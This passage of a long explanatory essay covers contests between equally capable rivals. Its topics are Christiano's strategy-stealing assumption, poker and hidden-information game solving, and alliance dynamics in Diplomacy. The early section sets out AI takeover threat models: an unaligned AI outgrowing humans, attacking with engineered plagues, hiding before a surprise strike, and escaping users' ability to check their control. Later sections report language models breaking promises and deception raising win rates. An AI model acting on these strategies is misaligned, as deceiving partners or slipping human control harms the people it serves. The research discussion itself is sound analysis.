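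Two members of the trio can match the pair by picking one of each colour, and they gain 0.5 between them just as the pair does. The third member has nobody to pair up with and loses 1. (With three or four players this can't happen, because a majority then faces a single opponent, and each of its members can copy one player.)

In larger versions with more colours, a coalition of almost two-thirds of the players can get only half the prize. This problem doesn't affect Christiano's 99%, which divides evenly into groups of the rival's size. Any leftover matters most when the majority is narrow, so even if the rival had 1.5%, copying would secure 98.48% for the humans instead of 98.5%.

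### Christiano's eleven failures

Taylor's model builds in the symmetry that Christiano needs, and most of his essay is about why the real contest might lack it. He lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, which fall roughly into these groups:

| What goes wrong | Failures on Christiano's list |
|---|---|
| Ability is not equal | people can build capable AI but can't align it |
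| Human values lose ground | values drift between generations; institutions pursue their own ends; people are easier to persuade of some values than others |
| One side is easier to hurt | humans have to stay alive; humans are open to manipulation |
| One side can threaten or gamble | threats in bargaining; recklessness |
| One side coordinates better | some values are easier to state and combine |
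| One side spends less on the future | humans also care about the present |
| Unclear | influence over simulated civilisations |

Christiano considers alignment the most important issue. If every sufficiently capable AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

Human bodies are an obvious weakness. An AI that cares only about paperclips could release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and the humans might have no equivalent attack. Machines could also be vulnerable, since they need complex infrastructure. But an aligned AI has a special reason to protect people, who may need time to work out what they want it to do.

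Coordination could favour the AIs because somebody might be able to write their goals down exactly. Several unaligned AIs could then agree on one combined goal and act as a single large organisation. The 99 human groups would have to negotiate over who controls anything they built together. Christiano doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because people already have reasonable ways of sharing control over resources.

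Humans also spend most of what they have on the present. If they put a tenth of their resources into influencing the future while the AI invests everything, the ratio of invested resources is 9.9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. The AI's expected share rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss and suggests that the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

A difference in growth rates would be much worse. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of one investor who doubles their money every year and another who triples it. If humans grew at the first rate and an AI at the second, an AI that started with 1% of the resources would overtake the humans in the twelfth year and have more than 99% after 24 years. The assumption therefore has to hold for growth above all, because even a small lasting difference in growth rates eventually outweighs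 any starting share.

### Threats and gambles

Christiano was least sure about threats. A group with 1% of the resources might demand half of the world and threaten to destroy all of it if refused. People who want the world to survive can't make the same threat credibly, however many of them there are.

The computer engineer Wei Dai has devised a small game in which such a difference decides the outcome. Players A and B compete for a prize that only one of them can win. Each values winning at 3 and an outcome with no winner at 0. A values a win by B at 2, but B sees no value in A winning.

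A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that nobody wins. If A passes, B gets the same three options. If B also passes, a coin toss decides the winner.

Backward induction gives the result. B would press, because a 60% chance of winning is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the coin toss is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering 2, so A surrenders at once.

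Both players have the same options and play perfectly, and A moves first. A still loses because it cares more than B does about avoiding the outcome with no winner. If A were as indifferent to B's success as B is to A's, A would press and win 60% of the time. If B cared as much about A's success as A does about B's, both would pass and each would win half the time. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case because the two players' payoffs don't add up to a fixed total.

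People who still find the assumption useful reply that a fixed total is a fair approximation for the very long run. They argue that once somebody had solved alignment, the main prize would be the resources of distant galaxies, and any that one side took would be lost to the other. They allow exceptions, such as a physical catastrophe that a small group could set off, destroying everything.

Dai doubts the approximation, because a race into space might use up much of the prize. In another of his models, two players each own half of one galaxy and spend some of it competing for a second. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

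(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b).

The last term is the contest success function with m equal to 1. At the *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player gains by changing its spending alone, each spends 0.25 and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, compared with the whole galaxy each could have had without a race.

The waste alone doesn't contradict the assumption, since the two players still end up with equal shares. The result changes if B wants only to expand and doesn't care what happens to the first galaxy. B then spends its entire half of that galaxy, A's best reply is to spend about 0.21 of a galaxy, and B takes 71% of the second galaxy. Two players who both dislike the waste could agree to avoid it, but B has no reason to accept such an agreement.

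How much this matters depends on what a side gains by using more resources. Close to the speed of light, a ship needs enormous amounts of energy to go only slightly faster, so a fleet that uses far less energy might do almost as well. Dai answers that the side using more resources could send more ships instead of faster ones.

### Exception or normal case?

Several critics accept most of Christiano's list and conclude that the strategy-stealing assumption usually fails. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences) would in many scenarios fail to stop dangerous ones, because attack may be easier than defence and people may not trust a friendly AGI enough to let it do what defence requires. He considers the assumption more or less false, because humans quarrel, follow laws and taboos,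 and make their AIs safer by making them less capable. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* is more tentative about whether attackers would win. It finds that the balance varies between domains, and concludes that a world with many advanced AIs might face an existential threat even after somebody had solved alignment.

A 2021 essay on the term's various uses argues that the assumption has little mathematical support. A majority takes nearly everything only in a very specific kind of game, and the theorem about copying requires the coalition to know the other players' strategies. The essay questions whether anyone could make the assumption true in practice. It still describes the idea as helpful for contests over a single resource, where both sides may already know how to get more of it and not need to copy each other.

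The theorems also assume that all the players act at once, so nobody can eliminate a rival before the rival moves. But an AI planning a surprise attack would hide first. Even if the humans were capable of an equally destructive attack, they couldn't use it against an enemy they didn't know existed.

Dai also objects that an aligned AI might be less capable in practice than an unaligned one. If it has to respect its user's judgement, it inherits the user's mistakes, while an unaligned AI doesn't have this constraint. He compares the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may see that the opponent is getting the better position, but can only keep up by handing every decision to a program of their own.

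Christiano replies that a sensible user would want that kind of help. The user would ask the AI to gather whatever resources are most useful and leave the user in control of them, but would not choose each step. This answers the objection if the user can check that they are still in control. Dai doubts that the user can check this, since the AI's strategies may be too complex or subtle for a person to understand.

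Christiano agrees that the assumption isn't strictly true, but he considers it close enough to the truth to be a reasonable starting point for asking how serious each failure would be. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to match a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from using it.

That last point helps his 99% far more than it helps one of two equal rivals, because neither rival is big enough to forbid the other anything. Each could still hope to get half by matching what the other does. But if only one of them were willing to risk destroying the prize, it could get more than half without being any stronger or more capable.

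## The view that chance and hidden information decide

Fog-of-war chess uses the normal board and pieces, but players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays the game better than any human. When Obscuro played 10,000 games against itself, White won 49%, Black won 34%, and only 16% were draws.

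Top engines draw nearly every game of normal chess, so hiding part of the board seems to turn most draws into wins. In the hidden-board version, players also win by capturing the king, and stalemate counts as a win. But making stalemate a win had little effect when AlphaZero played itself, so the hidden information is probably the main cause. On this view, a contest between equals who can't see everything, or who depend on dice or cards, will usually have a winner, and luck will decide who wins.

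Dice on their own don't change the nature of perfect play. In backgammon both players see the whole board and roll dice before each move. The value of a position p before the roll is

v(p) = the average, over all rolls, of the largest −v(q) that the roll allows,

where q is the position after the move. This is backward induction with an extra averaging step. Each roll has a best move, so a perfect player never has to choose at random.

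Hidden information changes the game more than chance does. If a player always made the same move in the same situation, an opponent who knew this could work out what the player was hiding. Zhang and Sandholm point out that in fog-of-war chess, such an opponent would essentially be playing normal chess against someone who still couldn't see the board. A perfect player therefore needs a *mixed strategy*, choosing moves at random in the right proportions.

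### A bluffing game

Ann and Bob each put one chip in a pot. Ann draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and looks at it without showing Bob. She can give up the pot or bet another chip. If she bets, Bob can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by adding a chip. If he calls, Ann wins with a high card and loses with a low one.

Ann should always bet a high card. What remains is how often she should bluff with a low card and how often Bob should call. Her average gain per hand, in chips, is:

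| | Bob always calls | Bob always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann always bluffs | 0 | +1 |
| Ann never bluffs | +½ | 0 |

If Bob knows that Ann always bluffs, he calls and she breaks even. If he knows that she never bluffs, he folds and she breaks even again. Suppose instead that she bluffs with a fraction b of her low cards. She gains (1 − b)/2 if Bob always calls and b if he always folds. The two gains are equal when b is ⅓, so at that fraction she gains ⅓ of a chip per hand whatever Bob does.

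Bob can do the same calculation. If he calls a fraction c of her bets, Ann gains 1 − c by always bluffing and c/2 by never bluffing. At c = ⅔ both equal ⅓, so by calling at that rate he keeps her from gaining more. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

Against Bob's strategy, Ann loses one chip on average when she bluffs, the same as when she gives up. She bluffs because Bob would otherwise have no reason to call her high cards. When both play perfectly, she wins five hands in nine, and the result of any one hand depends on the card and their random choices.

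If Ann bluffed half the time, Bob could call every bet and cut her average gain from ⅓ to ¼. The difference, 1/12, is her strategy's *exploitability*, which is how far its average result falls below the value of the game against the opponent best suited to beat it. But if Bob kept calling two bets in three, she would still gain ⅓. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) calls this a frequency mistake, meaning that the player makes reasonable moves in the wrong proportions and an equilibrium opponent doesn't punish it. Giving up a high card is a more basic mistake, because it loses Ann chips even against an opponent who isn't trying to exploit her.

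### The minimax theorem

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value of this kind. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average result when the players use the mixed strategies x and y. His *minimax theorem* states that

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee if the opponent knows x and chooses the best reply. The right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the first player to if the first player knows y. Because the two are equal, a perfect player can announce a mixed strategy in advance without losing anything, as long as the random choices stay secret.

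Zermelo's theorem gives chess one of three values, and perfect players get that value in every game. Von Neumann's value can be any number, such as ⅓ of a chip. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) points out that players get this value only on average over many games. In a symmetric game the value is zero, so two perfect players expect to break even, although either could win any particular game.

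The theorem also needs the game to be finite. In backgammon for money, players can repeatedly double the stakes. Strehl (2026), in *PureTD*, mentions positions in which endless redoubling seems to be correct, which would leave the average undefined, though nobody has formally proved this. (The guarantee also depends on there being only two players, since at a larger table two of them could work together against a third.)

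Being more capable doesn't remove this kind of chance. A superhuman Bob could calculate exactly how often Ann bluffs and still not know whether she is bluffing now. Von Neumann thought this was true to life, and once told Jacob Bronowski that "real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception."

### Solving a form of poker

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Each player has two private cards, and both use five shared cards. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁷ states, fewer than checkers, but it was harder to solve because the right play with one hand depends on how the player would have played other hands. Bowling's group at the University of Alberta announced an essentially complete solution in 2015.

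Their method is based on *regret*, which measures how much better a player would have done by always choosing a particular action. Suppose Bob looks back over many hands and finds he would have been six chips better off always calling and two chips better off always folding. Under a rule called regret matching, he chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so he calls the next bet with probability 6/8 and folds with probability 2/8.

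If both players keep doing this, their average regret per hand shrinks towards zero. Once neither could have gained more than a small amount ε per hand by playing any fixed strategy instead, their average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium. This also proves the minimax theorem.

Even a toy poker game with six cards has more than 10⁸⁶ fixed strategies, too many to keep a regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead keeps a regret for each action in each situation that a player can distinguish, and the toy game has only 288 such situations. *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) introduced the faster version that Bowling's group used. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so it returns to an action that did badly early on as soon as that action starts to do well.

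The group ran this method on 200 computers for 68.5 days. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds a hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. To judge whether this was small enough, the group imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years. After all those hands, about 61 million, the opponent would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of being behind.

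The solution also shows that the dealer has an advantage of between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds a hand, more than the 0.05 that professionals commonly aim to win from weaker opponents. The rules of Hex similarly favour the first player, but poker players take turns to deal, so the expected result between two equally good players is zero over an even number of hands.

### How luck hides a difference in skill

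The result of a single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, a hundred times a professional's edge of 0.05. Over n hands, the standard deviation of the average result falls to 5/√n. For 0.05 to lie outside the usual 95% margin of error,

1.96 × 5/√n = 0.05, so √n = 196 and n ≈ 38,000.

A player with this edge would pass the test only about half the time, because their results would fall short of 0.05 as often as they exceeded it. To pass four times in five, the player would need a match of about 78,000 hands.

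| Hands played | Chance that the better player is ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 84% |
| 38,000 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

Playing more hands helps identify the better of two unequal players, but when the players are exactly equal, each has a 50% chance of finishing ahead however long they play. Their average results per hand get closer together, while the typical gap in chips grows from about 50 big blinds after 100 hands to about 500 after 10,000.

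The *paradox of skill* is that luck accounts for more of the difference in results as players' abilities converge, even if everyone is improving. If skill and luck are independent, the variance of the players' results is the variance due to skill plus the variance due to luck. Suppose each player in a group plays 10,000 hands. Luck then contributes a standard deviation of 0.05 big blinds a hand, and its share of the variance depends on how widely the players' abilities differ:

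| Standard deviation of ability, in big blinds a hand | Share of the variance due to luck |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6% |
| 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0 | 100% |

The differences shrink quickly, as the Alberta group's older programs show. The group's 2007 entry in the annual computer poker competition lost 0.0274 big blinds a hand to Cepheus, and its 2011 entry lost 0.0080. By the calculation above, confirming these differences with ordinary deals takes about 128,000 hands for the 2007 program and 1.5 million for the 2011 one.

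Programs with close results could still be far from perfect. The 2011 program would have lost 0.106 big blinds a hand to the opponent best suited to beat it, about thirteen times what it lost to Cepheus. The 2009 entry did better against Cepheus than the 2008 one, although its exploitability, the amount it would lose to such an opponent, was much higher. Two programs can therefore look equal in a match while one has a far more serious weakness that its opponent isn't designed to look for.

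In chess, luck can't take over from skill in the same way because nothing is random or hidden. As chess engines converge, they draw.

### Stratego, fog-of-war chess and backgammon

Programs now beat the best humans at several games with much more hidden information than poker. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights.

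DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a Stratego website in 2022. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that those opponents were far below the top human level. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota's group then built Ataraxos, which cost less than $8,000 to train, against an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

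In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) did the same for an online war game in which players see only part of the map.

| Game | Program | Human opponent | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Ataraxos | Niemeijer | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | 85% |
| Barrage Stratego (8 pieces each) | Ataraxos | Niemeijer | 31 wins, 5 draws, 14 losses | 67% |
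| Fog-of-war chess | Obscuro | top-ranked player | 16 wins, 4 losses | 80% |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' agent | one of the two strongest players | 189 wins, 67 losses | 74% |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' agent | the other | 32 wins, 18 losses | 64% |

The programs are clearly stronger, but the humans still won some games in every match. Some of those wins could reflect weaknesses in the programs. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for a flaw and keep exploiting it. But even a perfect player would lose sometimes. Sokota and colleagues explain that strong Stratego play needs a lot of randomness, so competent players beat top ones more often than in chess. The shorter Barrage games involve more risk, and Niemeijer won a larger share of them.

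In fog-of-war chess, a complete beginner could beat Obscuro in three moves. White advances the c-pawn and then moves the queen to a4, where it may attack the black king without Black seeing it. As Black, Obscuro occasionally leaves its king exposed to this attack, and White takes the king. Zhang and Sandholm think this is probably part of perfect play, because defending against every hidden threat would weaken Black's play too much.

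They also describe an ending with only the two kings, which in normal chess is an immediate draw. Suppose both players know that the black king is in the corner on a8 and the white king is on c6, and it is White's turn. White secretly moves to b6 or c7, each with probability one half. Black can't see the white king and has to move. If White chose b6, only b8 is safe, and if White chose c7, only a7 is safe. White therefore captures the black king at least half the time, however well Black plays.

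Skill at handling hidden information can also look like luck. Players who faced Ataraxos said it always seemed to have the right pieces in the right places and that its gambles kept succeeding.

Backgammon programs reached top level much earlier, starting with Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. At least four strong new ones appeared in 2026, according to Strehl. One of them was HedgeHog, whose developer tested two versions against the network from the older GNU Backgammon over ten million games, with no program looking ahead. The HedgeHog versions won by averages of 0.03 and 0.07 points a game. A normal win is worth one point before any doubling, so luck with the dice would easily outweigh edges this small in a short match.

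### Language models at the poker table

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten general-purpose language models play two-player no-limit hold'em, in which a player can bet all their chips at once. To reduce the effect of luck, the models played every sequence of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000.

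Of OpenAI's two models, GPT-5.2 came first, winning an average of 0.47 big blinds a hand, and the smaller GPT-5 mini came last, losing 0.95. These differences are enormous by professional standards, yet GPT-5.2 won only between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. xAI's Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but finished third in chips won because of a few very large margins.

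A much smaller test gave a different result for GPT-5 mini. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played only 100 hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program. GPT-5 mini won 2.4 big blinds a hand, while the larger GPT-5 lost 0.7. The test was too short to rank the models, because each player starts Slumbot's games with 200 big blinds, and losing them all in one hand lowers a 100-hand average by 2.

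Provost and colleagues reduced the effect of luck in another way, by adjusting each result for how fortunate the cards and random choices had been. This gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands. They tested models against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to an equilibrium. Every model lost, and the best, GPT-5.3, lost 0.16 big blinds a hand.

The models also randomised too little. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could have guessed what it held. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the models' losses don't include what an opponent could have gained by exploiting such patterns. *PokerSkill* (2026) gave newer models a library of poker advice to consult, and concludes that this lets language models play at expert level without further training.

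### One round or many

Whether luck averages out in a real conflict depends partly on how much each side can lose and still continue. Suppose two equally good poker players play until one has all the chips. Each player's chance of winning equals their starting share of the chips, so a player who starts with 60% wins 60% of the time. This is the contest success function with m equal to 1. The larger side can still lose everything, but the average result is proportional to resources, as Christiano assumes.

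If one player has an edge of 0.05 big blinds a hand and both start with S big blinds, the better player's chance of winning is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−0.004·S)),

where 0.004 is twice the edge divided by the square of the standard deviation.

| Starting chips each, in big blinds | Chance that the better player wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 500 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

The contest is close to a coin toss when reserves are small. Large reserves prevent either side from losing everything in a short run of bad luck, so a small difference in skill usually decides the outcome.

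Even a long war of thousands of separate fights may not resemble the last row, because the luck in those fights may not be independent. If the results of any two hands had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average could never fall below 0.5 big blinds, ten times a professional's edge, regardless of the number of hands. In a conflict between AI systems, thousands of machines might run the same software. An attack that exploits a hidden flaw would then work against nearly all of them or none, so luck would not average out across the machines.

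Better scouting could reduce the role of luck. In fog-of-war chess, the number of positions consistent with what a player has seen can exceed a billion, but in Obscuro's games it averaged about 17,000, because both sides work to gain information. Even so, most of its games against itself had a winner. (Private information can also give equal rivals a reason to fight in the first place.)

The players can also change how much depends on luck. A side that expects to win a long contest should avoid large gambles, while a losing side has little reason to avoid them. In one game against the top-ranked human, Obscuro was losing and sent its queen on a long hunt for the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. The human could have defended easily or struck back, but didn't see the attack coming, and Obscuro won. An equally capable rival that falls behind in a war could likewise stake everything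 on one round, even if the other side had prepared for many.

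## The view that alliances decide

Ann, Bob and Carol have to divide a prize, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. Suppose Ann and Bob agree to take half each. Carol, who would get nothing, can offer Bob 60% to join her and keep 40% for herself. That leaves Ann with nothing, so she offers Carol half. The three players are equally able and nobody makes a mistake, but whoever is left out can always break an agreement by offering one of the other two a larger share.

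An equal split isn't stable, because any two players could drop the third and raise their shares from a third to a half. No other division is stable either. Any pair with less than the whole prize can do better by taking all of it, so a stable division would have to give every pair the whole prize. The totals of the three pairs would then add up to three prizes. But each player belongs to two pairs, so the totals can only add up to two.

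On this view, a contest among three or more equal players depends on who gets into the winning *coalition*, a group of players who act together against the others.

### What perfect play no longer guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfect player can secure the value of the game whatever the opponent does. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues point out in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) that this result does not generally extend to games with more players. A player can still secure whatever they would get if all the others united against them, but Ann, Bob and Carol would each get nothing in that case.

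Nash equilibria still exist, but one game can have several with different winners. In Odd One Out, three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from both of the others wins the whole prize. If all three match, they share it. Suppose Ann and Bob choose heads and Carol chooses tails, so Carol wins. If Ann alone switched to tails, Bob would win, so Ann gains nothing by switching. The same is true of Bob, and Carol already wins the whole prize, so this is an equilibrium. There are similar equilibria in which Ann or Bob wins, so perfect play is consistent with any of the three winning.

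People often complain about *kingmaking* in board games with three or more players, where a player who cannot win decides which of the others does. In Gifting, a game that Hughes and colleagues designed, each player starts with five chips of their own colour. On every turn, a player must give one of these chips to someone else or throw it away. When all the starting chips have been given or thrown away, whoever has received the most wins, and players who tie for first place share the prize. Suppose Ann and Bob have received two chips each, Carol has received none, and Carol has the last move. She can give her chip to Ann or Bob, who then wins, or throw it away, in which case they share the prize. She gets nothing in any case, so even a perfect player in her position would have no reason to prefer one of these moves.

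### A three-way duel

A three-person duel shows how a third player can make skill a disadvantage. Ann hits her target a third of the time, Bob hits two-thirds of the time, and Carol never misses. They take turns shooting in that order until only one is alive, and they may miss on purpose.

If all three are alive on Carol's turn, she shoots Bob, because she would rather face Ann next than Bob. Bob knows this, so he shoots at Carol on his turn. Neither of them shoots at Ann while the other is alive.

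Suppose Ann starts by firing into the air. Two times in three, Bob then kills Carol, and Ann has the first shot in a duel with Bob. Her chance w of winning that duel satisfies

w = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3)w, so w = 3/7.

One time in three, Bob misses and Carol kills him. Ann then gets a single shot at Carol, which hits with probability 1/3. Ann's chance of surviving is therefore

(2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 25/63.

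Bob survives if he hits Carol and then beats Ann, which has probability (2/3)(4/7) = 24/63. Carol survives if Bob and then Ann miss her, which has probability (1/3)(2/3) = 14/63.

| Ann's first shot | Ann survives | Bob survives | Carol survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 25/63 (40%) | 24/63 (38%) | 14/63 (22%) |
| At Carol | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| At Bob | 26% | 25% | 48% |

Ann does best by missing on purpose, and the perfect shot then has the worst chance of the three.

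Once Ann has missed, Bob and Carol could both improve their chances of winning with a deal. Bob would fire into the air, Carol would kill Ann, and Bob would get the first shot at Carol. That gives Bob a 2/3 chance and Carol 1/3. But after Bob has wasted his shot, Carol can double her chance to 2/3 by breaking the deal and killing him instead. Unless something forces Carol to keep her word, Bob should refuse.

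If all three were perfect shots, nobody would want to fire, because whoever killed one opponent would be killed by the other on the next turn.

### Alliances need trust

Hughes and colleagues call a situation like Bob and Carol's an *alliance dilemma*. Two players would do better by cooperating against the rest, but each is tempted to betray the other or afraid of being betrayed. To see how common this is, the researchers generated 1,000 random symmetric three-player games with two moves per player. In 54% of them, one player could create an alliance dilemma for the other two by sticking to a fixed strategy. These are the smallest games of their kind, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in larger ones.

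They also trained three learning programs to play Gifting. Two players who keep swapping chips finish ahead of the third and share the prize, but whoever gives first may get nothing back. All three programs learned to throw their chips away, so every game ended in a three-way tie. When the researchers replaced one program with a bot that copied its partner's moves, the partner learned to swap, and the two shared the prize.

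When two of the three programs could sign binding contracts and the third couldn't, those two took half the prize each and the third got nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for partners. Penalties for breaking an agreement also led to games in which two players got half each and the third got nothing. The programs had the same abilities and rules, so the result depended on which two made a deal.

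### What a coalition gains by communicating

Allies may be able to plan together before a game but not communicate during it. In *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) calculated how much worse allies do under this restriction.

In one of their games, three players each show one or two fingers, and a player who differs from both of the others pays each of them 1. Two allies who can coordinate fully toss one coin to choose the number they both show. The remaining player differs from them half the time and pays 2, for an average loss of 1. If the allies can only agree in advance on how often to show each number, and must then randomise separately, they gain nothing, because they sometimes fail to match and then one of them may have to pay.

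If the odd player *receives* 1 from each of the others, the allies don't need to communicate during play. They agree in advance that one will always show one finger and the other will always show two. The remaining player always matches one of them and loses 1.

The table gives the average result for the player outside the coalition. All of these games are fair if everyone plays independently at the symmetric equilibrium. In the versions of rock-paper-scissors, the odd player pays or is paid as before, but nobody pays if all three choices differ. In Guts, each player sees their own hand and decides whether to stay in. The best remaining hand wins the pot, and everyone else who stayed in must match the amount.

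| Game | Allies only plan in advance | Allies coordinate fully |
|---|---|---|
| One or two fingers, odd player pays | 0 | −1 |
| One or two fingers, odd player is paid | −1 | −1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, odd player pays | 0 | −4/3 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, odd player is paid | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Guts poker, one round | 0 | about −0.006 of the opening stake |

In 300 random three-player games with four moves each, allies who could only plan in advance gained on average about half as much as they would have with full coordination. The value of communication varies widely between games. In Guts, even full coordination gains allies very little.

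Taylor's coalition of 51 players, which takes nearly the whole prize by drawing one secret number, also needs full coordination. AI systems might coordinate more easily than people, because copies of one program that start with the same secret list of random numbers could make matching random choices without sending messages.

### Self-play in poker and Diplomacy

In two-player zero-sum games, a program can in principle learn perfect play by playing against itself. This isn't guaranteed with more players, but the method can still work. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus used it to reach superhuman strength at six-player poker in 2019. The rules of poker forbid players to team up, and players rarely need to cooperate during a hand, so a strong strategy does well against almost any group of opponents.

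In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins outright. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. An attack on a defended province usually needs support from another unit, which can belong to another player. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves. In a draw, players share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds.

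In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players. They then tested it in the full seven-player game by seating one program with six copies of another. The opponents included DipNet, which imitates human play, and SearchBot, which combines a model of human play with some looking ahead. If all seven players did equally well, each would score 14.3%.

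| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |

The two versions of DORA come closest here to being equal rivals. They were trained by the same method from different random starting values, yet each did badly when all its opponents were copies of the other.

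Bakhtin and colleagues think the two runs had settled into different equilibria. Two players who attack a neighbour together have to agree on which unit moves and which supports it, and the support fails unless the orders match exactly. Either arrangement works if everyone expects it. A newcomer who expects the other arrangement will get no help, even if nobody planned to exclude them.

DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy by self-play, did poorly in games with people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament in which each game had one program and six anonymous humans. DORA's average score over 50 games was 13%. Two versions of a newer program, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26%. Diplodocus also learned by self-play, but its training penalised it for straying too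 far from how people play.

Three experts judged the programs' play in the tournament without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with. Diplodocus could also commit to a partner more fully than people usually dare. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player admits they still avoid the program's full opening as Germany because it stakes everything on one alliance.

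### Negotiating in words

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate before they move. Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, reached human level at the game in 2022. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later analysis attributed Cicero's success mainly to better planning, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that an AI can win through alliances.

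General-purpose language models were much weaker at first. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three of the models tested could finish even a minimal version of the game. Later that year, Duffy and colleagues described the board in a way that let much smaller models play complete games. They had each model play France 20 times against six copies of the same small model, and scored it on how long it survived, how many centres it held and how early it won.

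OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6. When the researchers banned negotiation, o3's lead grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suggest that good relations with other powers had made o3 reluctant to attack them. If so, alliances can hold back a stronger player as well as help it, but 20 games per model is a small sample.

They also used another model to check whether four of the models kept their promises when playing as France. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The models kept most promises to stay neutral but broke about two-thirds or more of their promises to support another power's units.

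O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, tested the value of alliances more directly. They built a four-player game based on Risk, in which each player secretly aims to control two regions of the map. Players can negotiate in private, but nothing enforces their agreements. From 162 starting positions, language models normally won 22.2% of their games. A model that couldn't negotiate won 12.3%. A model told to stick to one partner won 16.7%, though that drop could be due to chance. Telling a model to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%.

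This is good evidence that isolated players do worse in that game. But O'Neill and colleagues designed the game to reward cooperation and make planning less important, and they consider planning more important in Diplomacy.

A weak player may also influence who wins without meaning to. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan (2026) had seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China. He changed only the instructions for Han, the weakest state, which never won.

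| Han's instructions | Most frequent winner |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reflection before each move | Yan, 7 of 11 games |
| Interpret a Tarot reading | Qin, 5 of 10 games |
| Interpret a partly scrambled I Ching text | Qi, 5 of 10 games |

Chan concludes that the changes came from the players' interactions and their memories of earlier games, since the readings did not predict Han's moves. However, the evidence that Han's instructions caused the differences is weak. Each row comes from a single series, and because the players remembered earlier games, a chance event early in the series could have shaped all the later results.

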